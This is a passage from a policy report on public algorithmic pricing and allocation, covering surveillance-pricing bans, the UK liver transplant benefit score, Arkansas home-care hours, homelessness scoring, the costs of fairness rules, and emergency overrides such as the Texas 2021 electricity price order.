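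Another approach is to vary the refund by person. Stanford HAI's *An Equitable Approach to Reducing Traffic Through Congestion Pricing* (2021) describes a scheme in which lower-income drivers get back more than they pay. Richer drivers get smaller refunds or none, because faster trips compensate them. In theory, nobody is worse off than before the toll. The researchers acknowledge that a city would first need to learn how different travellers value time and money, which requires a lot of data about their behaviour.

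### Personalised prices and the laws against them

A dynamic toll changes over time, but everyone who enters at a given moment pays the same price. Personalised pricing, which critics call surveillance pricing, charges people different prices for the same thing based on data about them. In Marketplace's *Why bans on surveillance pricing are gaining traction* (2026), the retail analyst Neil Saunders draws the same distinction and says shoppers find it very hard to tell when a price has changed.

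An experiment published in December 2025 drew public attention to differences in grocery prices. Consumer Reports and the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative had 437 volunteers look up the same groceries at the same time on Instacart, a delivery service. About three-quarters of the items had more than one price, and the highest was as much as 23% above the lowest. In one shop, a box of eggs cost between $3.99 and $4.79. Instacart said the differences came from random price tests that used no personal data, and it ended the tests later that month.

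Even if Instacart's price tests weren't personalised pricing, as the company claimed, shoppers had no way of knowing that. Public operators could face the same problem. A learning system has to try different prices to learn how people respond, and if it tries them on different people at the same time, it will look like a system that has profiled them.

A whistleblower at a large ride-hailing company alleged that its app charged people more when their phone battery was low. Smalley (2026), in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*, reports that New York's city council cited this case and that public evidence of how widely companies use the practice is limited. Saunders doubts that it is common among mainstream shops.

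Lawmakers have acted anyway. The position by early December 2026, as far as public reports show, was:

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Seattle's ban | Signed into law in October 2026 |
| New York City's ban, Introduction 0891-2026 | Passed by 44 votes to 5 on 12 November; awaiting the mayor's signature on 17 November |
| New York State's ban | Passed by the legislature in June; still unsigned in mid-November |
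| Bans in Maryland, Connecticut and New Jersey | Law |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) orders to nine companies | Issued in October; inquiry continuing |
| FTC policy statement | Draft |

New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, welcomed the council's vote. A city bill becomes law if the mayor neither signs nor vetoes it within 30 days. The FTC's orders require companies including Uber, Walmart and Target to explain how they use personal data to set prices and pay. A policy statement would tell companies how the agency interprets existing law but would not create a new ban.

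### Whether the bans reach a public operator

EPIC, a privacy group that campaigned for New York City's bill, reports in *New York City Becomes the Latest City to Ban Surveillance Pricing* that the bill bars businesses from letting an algorithm vary the price of a product or service between customers based on their personal data. The city's consumer protection department can fine a company up to $1,000 for each violation.

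A law aimed at businesses probably doesn't cover a public agency that sets its own tolls. It is even less likely to cover New York's congestion charge, because a state authority collects it. Private companies that run toll lanes under contract, as in Texas, are a harder case because they are clearly businesses but charge under terms that a public body has approved. Maryland's and New Jersey's laws concern grocery shopping, so they would not apply to tolls or electricity bills.

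New York City's bill may soon stop supermarkets from using a customer's data to raise the price of milk, but nothing in it would clearly stop a public body from using a driver's data to raise the toll on the only bridge into town. This gap is odd because drivers who need the bridge have less choice than shoppers, who can go to another store. Other laws on privacy, discrimination or toll rates might prevent such a toll, but they were not written for this purpose.

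### Discounts need data too

Extending the bans to public bodies without exceptions would also prohibit discounts for low-income drivers, because these are prices based on personal data. Under New York's congestion charge, drivers from low-income households who enrol pay half the daytime price after their first ten trips in a month. For someone who drives in on 20 days a month, this reduces the monthly bill from $180 to $135, and the yearly cost from 7.2% to 5.4% of a $30,000 income. To get the discount, drivers have to show that they have a low income or already receive certain benefits.

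The conflict is sharper in research on improving tolls. *Congestion Pricing for Efficiency and Equity* (2024) designs tolls for highways in the San Francisco Bay Area, some of which vary with how much each type of traveller is willing to pay. These tolls spread the cost of travel more evenly between groups. Yet the bans are meant to prevent estimates of what each customer is willing to pay, since an operator could use them either to protect travellers from high tolls or to charge them as much as they will pay.

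Past payments could also mislead a well-meaning operator. People pay more when they are rich, but also when they are desperate. A cleaner about to lose a job for lateness may accept a toll that a lawyer with a free morning would refuse. An operator that inferred wealth from past payments would then charge the cleaner more than the lawyer.

Published discounts avoid most of the problems of hidden personalisation, where customers never see the rule and may pay more. New York City's bill exempts genuine and transparent discounts, including those for veterans and students, and an income-based discount could reasonably qualify on the same principle. Drivers would apply for it knowing the rule, and it could only lower what they pay.

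The operator doesn't need to know who qualifies for the discount. A benefits office could check eligibility and send the billing system a yes or no for each account. The operator would calculate a single toll from traffic data, and the billing system would then apply the discount. To predict traffic, the operator would need to know roughly what share of drivers pay the lower price, but not their names or incomes.

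The form of the help also matters. *Credit-Based vs. Discount-Based Congestion Pricing* (2026) compares discounts with travel credits, which give eligible drivers a budget to spend on tolls. In the New York example, a monthly credit of $45 would save the driver as much as the discount. Once the credit ran out, each further trip would cost the full $9, so the driver would have more reason to avoid busy times than with a discount. That would reduce the crowding that Cook and Li found with half-price tolls. Equal rebates need even less information because they require no proof of income, but they send much of the money to people who don't need it.

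### The case for and against the bans

Supporters of the bans argue that anonymity used to protect customers, because a shopkeeper who didn't know what each person could afford had to set one price for everybody. George Slover of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Smalley that personalised pricing removes this protection, and that people find it "viscerally offensive" to be sized up. A single public price is also easier to check, since two customers can compare receipts.

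Personalised prices can be lower than a uniform price as well as higher. Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra (2023) ran a pricing experiment at ZipRecruiter, an online recruitment company, and used machine learning to tailor prices to each business customer. They estimated that more than 60% of customers would pay less than under the most profitable single price. Customers as a group would still lose, because the others would pay considerably more, while the company's profit would rise by 19%. A ban on personalised pricing would therefore have left customers better off as a group, but most of them would have paid more.

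Whether that trade is worthwhile depends partly on who the 60% are. A ban could be regressive if they are mostly poorer people, or progressive if they are people with the time to shop around. ZipRecruiter's customers were employers, so the experiment can't show which is true for groceries or tolls.

The argument for personalised prices is weaker for a public operator. A company needs to find out what customers will pay because it has no better way to offer lower prices to those who can't afford the standard one. A public body can check a person's income directly, with their consent, and give a discount on terms published in advance. It also has no mandate to charge each person the most they will pay, and people often can't avoid paying its prices. A sensible rule would ban public operators from using personal data to calculate the price itself, and would allow discounts only under published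 criteria, with a right to apply and to appeal the decision.

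## Allocating public services without prices

When a public body gives away a scarce service, a ranking determines who gets it. People below the cut-off go without, however much they want the service, whereas a customer offered a discount can still choose whether to buy. Allocation involves three steps, each of which requires somebody to make a value judgement. The system makes a prediction about each applicant, ranks applicants by a priority score, and then assigns the places using a matching rule.

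### Where the value judgements enter

The choice of what to predict can decide who comes first. The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, describes three goals that NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that allocates donated organs in the UK, considered for its liver scheme. Need puts the patient who would die soonest without a transplant first. Utility favours whoever would live longest after one, and benefit favours whoever would gain the most extra days. Suppose doctors could predict perfectly how long three patients would live over the next five years:

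| Patient | Days alive without a transplant | Days alive with one | Days gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1,000 | 900 |
| B | 900 | 1,700 | 800 |
| C | 400 | 1,500 | 1,100 |

Need picks A, utility picks B and benefit picks C. Better medical data would not settle which of them should get the liver.

Whoever writes the score must also decide how far ahead to look. Suppose a 30-year-old would live 3 years without a transplant and 35 with one, while a 65-year-old would live 1 year without and 12 with. The transplant adds 32 years to the younger patient's life and 11 to the older one's. If the score counts only the next five years, the gains shrink to 2 years and 4 years, and the older patient ranks first.

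Rules about who goes first can override any score. On 2 December 2026, NHS Blood and Transplant announced that from the following week children would get much higher priority for suitable adult hearts. According to The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026), the old rules put children behind adults whenever the donor was 16 or older. Children were waiting five times longer than adults, and doctors and families had pressed for the change.

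The matching rule determines how far down the list a place can be offered and what happens when someone declines it. Surgeons can refuse a liver on a patient's behalf, so the patient with the top score gets an offer but not necessarily a transplant. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* recorded up to 18 offers to named patients for a single donor, and one patient received 34 offers.

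### The UK's liver score and its younger patients

The scheme began in March 2018. It covers livers from donors who died of a brain injury, about half of the supply, and doctors at each transplant centre still choose who gets most of the others. It replaced regional allocation with a national ranking and took benefit as its goal. For each liver, a program makes two predictions about every matching patient, both limited to the next five years:

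transplant benefit score = expected days alive with this liver − expected days alive without it

NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* states that the scheme aims to gain more years of life from donated livers and reduce deaths on the waiting list.

In the scheme's first two years, fewer patients died waiting, and survival after a transplant did not fall. The improvement has been less steady since. Before the scheme, 10 to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. NHS Blood and Transplant reports yearly figures of 6 to 12% since the scheme began.

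Younger patients lost priority on the liver transplant waiting list. Social Care Today's *Liver transplant waiting list limbo enforced on young people* reports that patients aged 26 to 39 used to wait 172 days on average, about 40 days longer than those over 60, and that this gap then grew to 156 days. The figures come from the BBC's *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants*, whose headline is misleading because the gap, not the wait, roughly quadrupled.

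Researchers traced the cause by modelling the score with records from Edinburgh's transplant unit. On standard measures of liver disease, patients aged 60 and over were no sicker than those aged 25 to 49, but their typical score was nearly twice as high:

| Median prediction | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Days alive without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Days alive with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
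| Transplant benefit score | 706 | 1,317 |

The five-year limit explains much of this. Both groups should survive most of the five years after a transplant, so they differ only in how long they would be expected to live without one. Five years is 1,826 days, so a patient whom the program expects to live 861 days without a transplant can score at most 965, even if the operation is certain to succeed.

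In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues describe some younger patients as seemingly unable to get a transplant however ill they were. Many younger patients would have needed extremely severe disease to score high enough to be offered a liver, while some older patients could reach such a score before they were ill enough to qualify for the waiting list. The American and Eurotransplant schemes, by contrast, did not prioritise by age.

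NHS Blood and Transplant told the BBC that somebody has to make difficult decisions and that the system saves lives. This defence has some merit, because death rates evened out across age groups under the scheme, which suggests that older patients had fared worse before. But survival rates don't capture everything that waiting does to people. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient groups, a patient who got a liver at 39 describes waiting more than three years and being too ill to work by the second year.

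Doctors and journalists did the most to expose the problem. *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and Harrison, 2023), a letter to the *Lancet*, reported implausible results and argued for more transparency. The responsible body updated the score's estimates in October 2022, more than four years after the launch, and in May 2023 it stopped counting whether a patient was in hospital, but it kept the five-year limit.

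A full review recommended going further. PSC Support's *NLOS*, the charity's comment on a September 2025 draft, supports the draft's proposals for a need-based score that includes quality of life and does not use unadjusted age. It also complains that fixes agreed earlier had gone unimplemented for more than five years. The review was complete by the end of 2025. Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, reported that Ian Rowe, one of the doctors behind the *Lancet* letter, would lead the implementation with Lisa Mumford. It is unclear whether the new rules have been used to rank any patient yet.

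### Home-care hours in Arkansas

Arkansas pays carers to help disabled people live at home through Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Nurses visited each person and used their own judgement to set the weekly hours of care until January 2016, when the state switched to a formula. Under the new system, a nurse asked more than 280 questions, a program used about 60 of the answers to sort people into 23 groups, and each person's group determined their hours.

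State officials wanted similar people to get similar help, which the nurses' judgement had not guaranteed. The formula allocated hours by group, based on research into how much care people in different conditions tended to use. It did not estimate what a particular person needed to eat, wash and get out of bed. A few different answers could also move someone into another group and remove many hours of care a week.

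Close to half of the roughly 8,000 people in the programme lost hours of care, while many others gained hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and needed help with most daily tasks, went from 56 hours a week to 32.

People knew about the cuts immediately, but the nurses who told them could not explain the reasons. Kevin De Liban of Legal Aid of Arkansas went to court, and the litigation revealed how the formula worked. The software had mishandled cerebral palsy, among other conditions, and given hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, usually too few. Nobody outside the state's offices could have found that error from a letter announcing a new total.

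A federal judge ruled in 2016 that Arkansas's notices did not adequately explain the cuts. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against the formula's use. It found that the people suing were likely to prove that the state had not given the public proper notice of the change from nurses' judgement to a formula. A trial judge struck the formula down in May 2018 because of the way the state had adopted it. None of these rulings barred the use of a formula to set care hours, so a state that gave proper notice could have adopted much the same one.

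In 2019, Arkansas switched to a table of standard times for tasks such as bathing and dressing, which nurses apply to each person. This is an improvement because a person can dispute a single line of the table, but someone still had to decide how long each task should take.

### A homelessness score that ranked groups unequally

American communities that receive federal money for homelessness services must use a standard assessment to decide who gets help first. Many adopted a questionnaire called the VI-SPDAT, from the consultancy OrgCode and the nonprofit Community Solutions. An interviewer asks about topics such as hospital visits, violence, drug use and mental health, and a single adult can score up to 17 points. The guidance recommended supportive housing for people with 8 points or more, shorter-term help with rent for those with 4 to 7, and no housing programme for those with 3 or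 fewer.

The questionnaire was meant to help house the people in most danger. In 2019, Catriona Wilkey and colleagues at C4 Innovations compared its scores by race in communities in Oregon, Virginia and Washington State. White people scored higher on average than people of colour, so they qualified for supportive housing more often. Most sections of the questionnaire picked up problems that white respondents were more likely to report.

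Unequal average scores do not prove bias, because one group may really be in more danger. A better test is whether people with the same score later suffer the same amount of harm. There was still good reason to suspect bias, because the points depended on telling a stranger about drug use or mental illness, and people who distrust officials or were never diagnosed may well answer no.

By early 2021, OrgCode had announced that it would phase out the questionnaire. Allegheny County had already replaced it with the model described at the start of this report, which predicts whether a person will enter a psychiatric hospital, go to jail or make at least four emergency room visits within a year. Using public records avoids the awkward interview but introduces other distortions, since jail records reflect whom the police arrest as well as who is in danger.

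Lingwei Cheng and colleagues (2024) found that the new scores, unlike the old ones, were spread similarly across racial groups. But they found no evidence that the switch had narrowed the gap between how often white and Black people got housing. They attributed this partly to a backup questionnaire, which the county uses when a person's records are thin, and partly to eligibility rules on matters such as military service and long-term homelessness.

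No single tool has replaced the VI-SPDAT nationally. Los Angeles was still using it years after OrgCode's announcement, while university researchers worked with the local agency on a shorter set of questions.

### What a fairness rule costs

A responsible body that finds such a gap may decide to require a fair share of places for each group. The cost of a fairness rule is the share of the total benefit that the rule gives up:

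cost = 1 − (total benefit under the rule / highest possible total benefit)

Suppose there are 100 places. The first group has 150 applicants who would gain 10 each, and the second has 50 who would gain 8 each. Serving only the first group yields 1,000. If each group gets places in proportion to its number of applicants, the total is 75 × 10 + 25 × 8 = 950, a cost of 5%. Other rules cost more:

| Rule | Places for the first group | Places for the second group | Total benefit | Cost |
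|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 100 | 0 | 1,000 | 0% |
| Proportional shares | 75 | 25 | 950 | 5% |
| Raise the lower average | 70 | 30 | 940 | 6% |
| Equal numbers | 50 | 50 | 900 | 10% |

Raising the lower average means making the worse-off group as well off as possible. With proportional shares, the average gain per applicant is 5 in the first group and 4 in the second. Moving five places from the first group to the second brings the averages to about 4.7 and 4.8.

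Eaton, Hussing and colleagues (2025), in *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces*, develop ways to train a policy on a rule of this kind, even with a great many overlapping groups. Checking one characteristic at a time can miss serious unfairness. If Black women and white men received every place, an audit could find equal shares for men and women and for Black and white applicants, although Black men and white women had received nothing. Ten yes-or-no characteristics produce 1,024 combinations, too many for a board to review by hand.

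The 5% loss in the example is only as reliable as the estimate that each member of the second group gains 8. If the score is too low and they would really gain 10, proportional shares don't reduce the total gain. If they would gain 12, proportional shares produce a total of 1,050, more than serving the first group alone. A board should ask how well the gains have been measured before it accepts that fairness lowers the total.

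The loss from a fairness rule can also change over time. Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, model a decision-maker, such as a lender, that selects people by a single score. People who succeed gain points and people who fail lose them. The fairness rule limits the gap between two groups' average scores after the selection. Jabbari and Wang measure the loss with the formula above, but for the worst case the model allows.

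In the worst case, a rule against widening the gap between two groups' average scores can eliminate close to 100% of a lender's profit in a single round, even if the groups are nearly identical. This can happen when almost everyone in two groups of 1,000 borrowers would default, and the only reliable borrower belongs to the group with the slightly higher average score. Lending to that person is the lender's only source of profit, but it would raise that group's average further, so the rule forbids the loan. That profit is tiny, so a high worst-case percentage doesn't necessarily mean a large loss.

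Over many rounds, the cost can almost disappear. Jabbari and Wang study "investment" policies, which also select people who would lose the lender money today but whose scores should rise. As these people's scores approach the maximum, the gap narrows and later profits outweigh the early losses. In a simulation with a million people and 100 rounds, the investment policy reduced the gap and earned more than every alternative, including one that maximised immediate profit.

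Similarly, in the example with 100 places, serving 25 people from the second group might teach staff how to help them, so that each person served from that group gains 10 from the next year on. The scheme would then give up 50 in the first year and nothing afterwards, which is 0.5% of the total gain over ten years. If staff learn nothing, the loss stays at 5%.

This is encouraging for lending or job training, but it hardly applies to organ allocation. The model assumes either that failures are rare or that each person gets many tries. It also sets no limit on the number of places, an extension Jabbari and Wang leave to future work. When livers are scarce, giving one to a patient means passing over another, who may die before the next round.

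### Learning only from the people served

An operator that retrains its scoring model on its own results sees how the service worked only for people who received it. Suppose a scheme has 100 places a year, enough applicants to fill them who would gain 10 units each, and 50 applicants with an unusual condition who would gain 12. If the model estimates the gain for those 50 at 6, they never get a place, so the operator never gets the data that would correct the estimate. The scheme loses 100 units of benefit every year.

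If the error runs the other way, so that the score is 12 and the true value is 6, the 50 applicants get places first, their results are lower than predicted, and retraining soon corrects the estimate. Retraining therefore tends to remove overestimates and leave underestimates in place. A group that is undervalued at the start can stay undervalued indefinitely, even as the operator's accuracy keeps improving for the people it serves.

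Past decisions can also distort the records a model learns from. Rich Caruana and colleagues (2015) described a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. These patients did die less often in the hospital records, because doctors had sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have discharged some of the patients in most danger.

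Something similar may have happened with livers. The benefit score relies on an estimate of how long people survive without a transplant, which is based on patients who stayed on the waiting list. If doctors used to operate first on the sickest young patients, the young patients left waiting were healthier than average, and the score would overstate how long young people can wait. The researchers who modelled the Edinburgh patients warned that biases in waiting-list data might make the predictions less accurate.

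In the UK, doctors at each centre choose who gets most of the livers outside the national scheme. This is an accidental safeguard, because some patients with low scores receive transplants anyway and the national registry records how they do. PSC Support calls these livers a lifeline for some of its members. Doctors don't pick the low-scoring patients at random, though, so their results are an imperfect guide to how others with low scores would fare.

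### Lotteries, exploration and review dates

The mildest remedy is to draw lots among applicants whose scores are too close to separate. Suppose 10 places remain and 40 applicants have scores within the margin of error. The top 10 would gain an average of 8.2 units of benefit each, and the whole group an average of 8.0, so a lottery loses about 2 units in a scheme worth roughly 1,000. In return, no one is refused a place because of a meaningless difference in scores. Since only chance separates the winners from the losers, comparing them later also shows what the service achieved.

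In 2008, Oregon could add about 10,000 people to its Medicaid programme and around 90,000 signed up, so the state held a lottery. Because the selection was random, comparing the people drawn with the rest gave clearer evidence of the effects of coverage than a ranking by need could have. Amy Finkelstein, Katherine Baicker and colleagues made this comparison and found that coverage reduced depression and financial strain, but they found no significant improvement in blood pressure or other physical measures over two years.

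The liver scheme also uses chance, in a smaller way. Some patients have conditions that the benefit score does not suit, such as unbearable itching, and they wait in a separate queue ordered mainly by waiting time. A random draw decides which queue gets each liver first, which gives these patients a chance even though they would always lose a direct comparison with the others. NHS Blood and Transplant reports that 491 of 4,910 livers, or 10%, went to the separate queue first.

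Lotteries among near-equals won't help the 50 applicants with the unusual condition, because their scores are far below the cut-off. The operator would have to explore, which means deliberately giving some places to people whose scores are too low to qualify. Suppose it reserves 5 of the 100 places for these applicants. If the score is right and they gain only 6 units each, the scheme loses 20 units a year, or 2%. If they gain 12 each, it gains 10 units a year, starting in the first year.

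Learning from the reserved places takes time. If individual results have a standard deviation of 6, results from 5 people provide little information. After four years, the average of 20 results would usually fall within about 2.7 of the true figure, close enough to tell 12 from 6. A small programme, or one that takes years to show results, might never yield enough information to justify the reserved places.

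Many people object to experimenting on those in need, who can't freely consent when they have nowhere else to go. In 2010, New York City tested Homebase, a programme to keep families out of homeless shelters, by randomly turning away half of about 400 families. Local politicians demanded that the city stop. The evaluation later found that families offered help spent fewer nights in shelters, but this finding did little to help the families who had been turned away.

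Defenders of such trials reply that a scarce programme turns people away regardless, and that ranking applicants by an untested score is also an experiment, but one that teaches nobody anything. This argument is convincing when the evidence can't distinguish between applicants, which is roughly the condition doctors use to justify randomised trials. It fails when the score is clearly informative. For example, nobody should draw lots between a patient with sudden liver failure and one who can safely wait a year, and the UK handles such emergencies separately.

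Exploration is also harder to defend when it takes away something people already have. Arkansas could reasonably have given extra hours of home care to a random sample of people to see whether they stayed healthier and out of hospital. Cutting hours at random to see who coped would have been indefensible, even if the agency could have learned as much from it. In either case, people outside the agency should approve the trial first and have the power to stop it.

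The mandate can also set fixed review dates, which require no experiment. A score can lapse after, say, two years unless the responsible body renews it, using evidence on what happened to both the people who were served and those who were passed over. Hospital, shelter and death records can supply some of that evidence without changing anyone's place in the queue. The liver scheme had regular monitoring from the start, yet agreed changes were delayed for years, so the body also needs money and staff to change the software when a review finds a fault.

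## Emergencies, manual override and fallback

An override is a human decision that temporarily replaces the operator's output. It may be needed within the hour during a blackout or after a crash on a toll road, whereas a scheduled review can take years to change a priority score. One of the best-documented examples, and a very expensive one, is the price order that Texas regulators issued in February 2021.

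### Cheap electricity in a blackout

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid and the wholesale market for about 90% of the state's electricity demand. The Public Utility Commission, the state regulator, oversees ERCOT. The commission also has a market monitor, an independent company that checks prices and market participants' conduct.

In mid-February 2021, a winter storm froze almost half of Texas's generating equipment just as people turned up their heating. Early on 15 February, the grid operator, ERCOT, ordered network companies to start cutting off customers. According to the Supreme Court of Texas' *Public Utility Commission of Texas v. Luminant Energy Company LLC* (2024), the grid's frequency was at or below 59.4 hertz for just over four minutes that morning. If it had stayed there for nine minutes, the whole grid would have failed, leaving the state without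 power for weeks or even months. The blackouts eventually reached about 20 gigawatts and affected about 4 million consumers, S&P Global reported.

The wholesale price should then have been at its cap of $9,000 per megawatt-hour, which was also the regulator's figure for what customers would pay to avoid losing power. Instead it fell at times to about $1,200.

This happened because the software priced only the demand that was still connected. The town from the start of this report has 145 megawatts of demand and 140 on offer. If the grid company cuts off 10 megawatts of customers, demand drops to 135, the power plants can cover it, and the price is the older gas plant's $80. If the company cuts off 60 megawatts, the price falls to $30, so electricity appears less scarce even though more people have lost power.

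ERCOT had anticipated part of this problem. Before setting the final price, its software added back the demand removed by some other emergency measures, such as large users switching off under contract. ERCOT's *TAC Report* (2021) records a rule change, made after the storm, that added blackouts to these measures. During the blackouts, ERCOT was also holding some power in reserve to keep the grid stable, and it believed that the formula counted those reserves as a sign that the blackouts were over.

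### Thirty-three hours too long

The commission held an emergency meeting on the evening of 15 February and ordered ERCOT to make its scarcity prices reflect the customers being cut off. ERCOT staff raised the price to $9,000 by manually entering a value into the formula. ERCOT called off the last blackouts at 23:55 on 17 February but kept the price at $9,000 until 09:00 on 19 February, 33 hours later.

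The market monitor objected in a letter of 4 March, quoted by the law firm Mayer Brown (2021), which put the extra period at 32 hours and the extra cost at $16 billion. A week later, Potomac Economics (2021), the company that serves as monitor, explained that correcting the price would not save consumers $16 billion, because many suppliers owned power plants or had bought electricity in advance and so did not pay the market price for all their electricity.

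After netting out what each company bought and sold, the monitor estimated that correcting the energy price would shift $3.2 billion between companies. Generators had received another $1 billion as compensation for not producing power that nobody needed. A separate error in the price of reserves accounted for $900 million, which brought the total to $5.1 billion. The $3.2 billion is the net change in payments through ERCOT, while the $16 billion is the overpricing of all the energy in the market. Some news reports mistakenly described the smaller figure as a reduced estimate.

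Even the net figure was enough to ruin companies. Potomac Economics' *2021 State of the Market Report for the ERCOT Electricity Markets* (2022) says that companies left unpaid more than $3 billion that they owed ERCOT for the storm as a whole. Several electricity retailers had to leave the market.

### Households on wholesale tariffs

Most Texas households paid a fixed rate, which protected them at first. Customers of a retailer called Griddy paid the wholesale price plus $9.99 a month. At the cap of $9,000 per megawatt-hour, or $9 per kilowatt-hour, a home that used 40 kilowatt-hours a day would owe $360 a day. ABC13's *Texas energy provider sued over electric bills during winter storm* (2021) describes a woman whose bill was about $9,000 instead of her usual $200 to $250.

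The Texas Tribune's *Griddy Energy customers may be off the hook for exorbitant energy bills* (2021) reports that Griddy collected money automatically from customers' bank accounts and credit cards during the storm. When the company filed for bankruptcy in March, about 24,000 former customers owed it $29.1 million, according to the Texas Attorney General, or roughly $1,200 each.

A settlement that August cancelled unpaid charges for 15 to 19 February, according to CBS News' *Griddy Energy settles with Texas, releasing customers from $9,000 power bills*. Customers who had already paid had to file a claim, which left them worse off than those who still owed money. KSAT reported that the Texas Legislature also approved a ban on wholesale electricity plans for homes.

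### The safety limit that would have raised the price

Texas already had an automatic limit for long periods of high prices. Once a hypothetical new gas plant would have earned three times the annual cost of building one, the cap was supposed to fall from $9,000 for the rest of the year, to

low cap = the larger of $2,000 and (50 × the price of gas)

The low cap was $2,000 or fifty times the price of gas, whichever was higher. Gas had usually cost around $3 per million British thermal units, so the cap would normally have been $2,000. During the storm, gas rose above $400, which put the cap above $20,000. The commission suspended the low cap before it could take effect.

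The designers presumably linked the cap to the gas price so that plants could always cover their fuel costs. But an emergency can raise the gas price a hundredfold, so a cap meant for emergencies shouldn't depend on it.

### Whether the override was right

One argument for raising the price is that some gas plants would otherwise run at a loss. Texas rules set the estimated running cost of a gas plant built for peak demand at ten times the price of gas. With gas at $400, that is $4,000 per megawatt-hour, so a plant paid $1,200 would lose $2,800 on every megawatt-hour it produced. Texas also pays generators only for the electricity they produce, not for standing ready, so high prices during shortages are meant to reward plants that can run.

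Arthur D'Andrea, who chaired the commission by then, gave lawmakers a different reason for keeping the price up after the blackouts. He said large industrial users were still being asked to hold down their demand on 18 February so that homes could be reconnected sooner, and that with a lower price they might have restarted too early and caused new blackouts. ERCOT's chief executive, Bill Magness, called the decision "a judgment call" that he had made after consulting D'Andrea's predecessor (Watson, 2021). He was worried about the surges in demand expected on the next two mornings.

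Critics of the whole override can point out that a higher price could not thaw frozen plants. Some of the blackouts had also cut power to natural gas facilities, which reduced the fuel supply further. The monitor's criticism was narrower, since it agreed that the price should be at the cap during blackouts. But it said that afterwards ERCOT had more generation running than it needed, offered at prices far below $9,000. It accepted reimbursing generators for those hours if their market income didn't cover their operating costs.

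The monitor has the better argument about the last 33 hours, because ERCOT could have paid particular plants to stay on and particular factories to stay off without charging $9,000 for every megawatt-hour in the market. Magness's fear that the blackouts would return was reasonable, though, and nobody can know whether they would have returned on those two mornings.

The courts instead considered whether the commission had the power to issue its orders. Luminant, a power company that said it had lost about $1 billion buying electricity at the cap, argued that state law left prices to competition. In March 2023, an appeals court agreed and struck down the orders. Liebmann and Pitts (2023), two energy lawyers, warned in *ERCOT Winter Storm Uri Repricing Decision from Third Court of Appeals* that this reasoning might make any price cap unlawful, including those that protect customers.

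Plautz (2024) reports in *Court finds Texas was right to max out electricity prices* that the state Supreme Court reversed the decision by 7 votes to 0 in June 2024. The judges held that competition sometimes has to yield to keeping the grid reliable, and that the commission decides when. They declined to say whether the price increase had been necessary, or whether the price or the blackouts saved the grid. The headline therefore overstates the ruling. The court found the orders lawful, but that doesn't settle the monitor's complaint that ERCOT went beyond them.

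### The cap rules since the storm

The highest price in Texas has been $5,000 since January 2022, and the low cap is now a flat $2,000. Under the 2021 rule change, the software sets the price at its maximum for as long as ERCOT is ordering blackouts across the system. The power company RWE challenged that rule, but according to the law firm Reed Smith, the Supreme Court held that the appeals court had no jurisdiction over the case.

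A second rule limits how long a crisis price can last. Under the Public Utility Commission of Texas' *Order Adopting Amendments to 16 TAC §25.509*, signed in November 2023, the cap drops to $2,000 once the price has been at its maximum for 12 hours out of any 24. The lower cap stays for at least 24 hours. If ERCOT declares an energy emergency, the lower cap stays until 24 hours after the emergency ends. In February 2021, this rule would have brought the price down after 12 hours at the cap and kept it down throughout the disputed 33 hours.

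With gas at $400 per million Btu, a price cap of $2,000 per megawatt-hour would cover only half of a gas plant's running cost, so ERCOT reimburses plants for the rest and shares the cost among buyers. Suppose customers use 50,000 megawatt-hours in an hour, of which 10,000 come from gas plants that cost $4,000 per megawatt-hour to run. If all the power is priced at $9,000 per megawatt-hour, the hour costs $450 million. With the $2,000 cap, it costs $120 million, including $20 million in reimbursements.

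During the consultation, an association of electricity retailers asked for a cap of $1,500, arguing that after so many hours at the maximum price, plants are probably offline for reasons other than price. The commission kept the cap at $2,000, partly to limit the need for reimbursements.

### Prices that follow their rule and fail their purpose

The $1,200 price in Texas was correct under the rule, which required the software to match offers with connected demand. But the rule was meant to produce prices that showed how scarce electricity was, and this price made it seem plentiful. Rules often fail to serve their purpose in a crisis because the people who wrote them had ordinary days in mind.

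On Interstate 64 in Norfolk, Virginia, a driver photographed an express-lane toll of $18.15 one Monday morning, after a crash had left only one express lane open. WTKR's *VDOT responds to reports of $18 express lane toll on I-64* quotes the state transport department as saying that sensors had detected dense, slow traffic and the algorithm had raised the toll in response. The department said such spikes are meant to send more drivers to the free lanes.

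That is a sensible aim, but a toll is a poor way to achieve it after a crash. A high toll normally buys a fast trip, but drivers who paid $18.15 that morning ended up in a queue. Those who didn't know about the crash could have taken the high toll as evidence that the express lanes were worth the money, as some drivers apparently did in the Minnesota experiments. A sign saying that the lanes were blocked would have given all drivers the information they needed, including those rich enough to ignore the price.

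Uber has had to override its automated prices during emergencies. When a gunman took hostages in a café in central Sydney in December 2014, people leaving the area pushed up demand, and Uber's software raised fares to a minimum of A$100. Higher fares normally attract drivers to a busy area, but here they made it more expensive to flee and encouraged drivers to head towards a siege. Uber then offered free rides out of the area and refunded those who had paid. After the London Bridge attack in June 2017, staff suspended surge pricing manually once they learned what was happening.

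In July 2014, after complaints about fares during storms, Uber agreed with New York State's attorney general to limit its fares in emergencies. They may not exceed the normal range of the previous 60 days, excluding the three most expensive days. If the highest multiples of the standard fare on different days were 4, 3.5, 3 and 2.5, the limit is 2.5 times that fare. Uber can calculate this limit before an emergency begins.

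### The parts of a sound override

Each of these cases shows something an override needs. The first is a trigger, a measurable event that staff can use to recognize when the ordinary price no longer applies. Uber's staff had to hear about an attack before they could act. A toll agency could use a police report of a blocked lane, which arrives sooner than public complaints and doesn't depend on the toll software.

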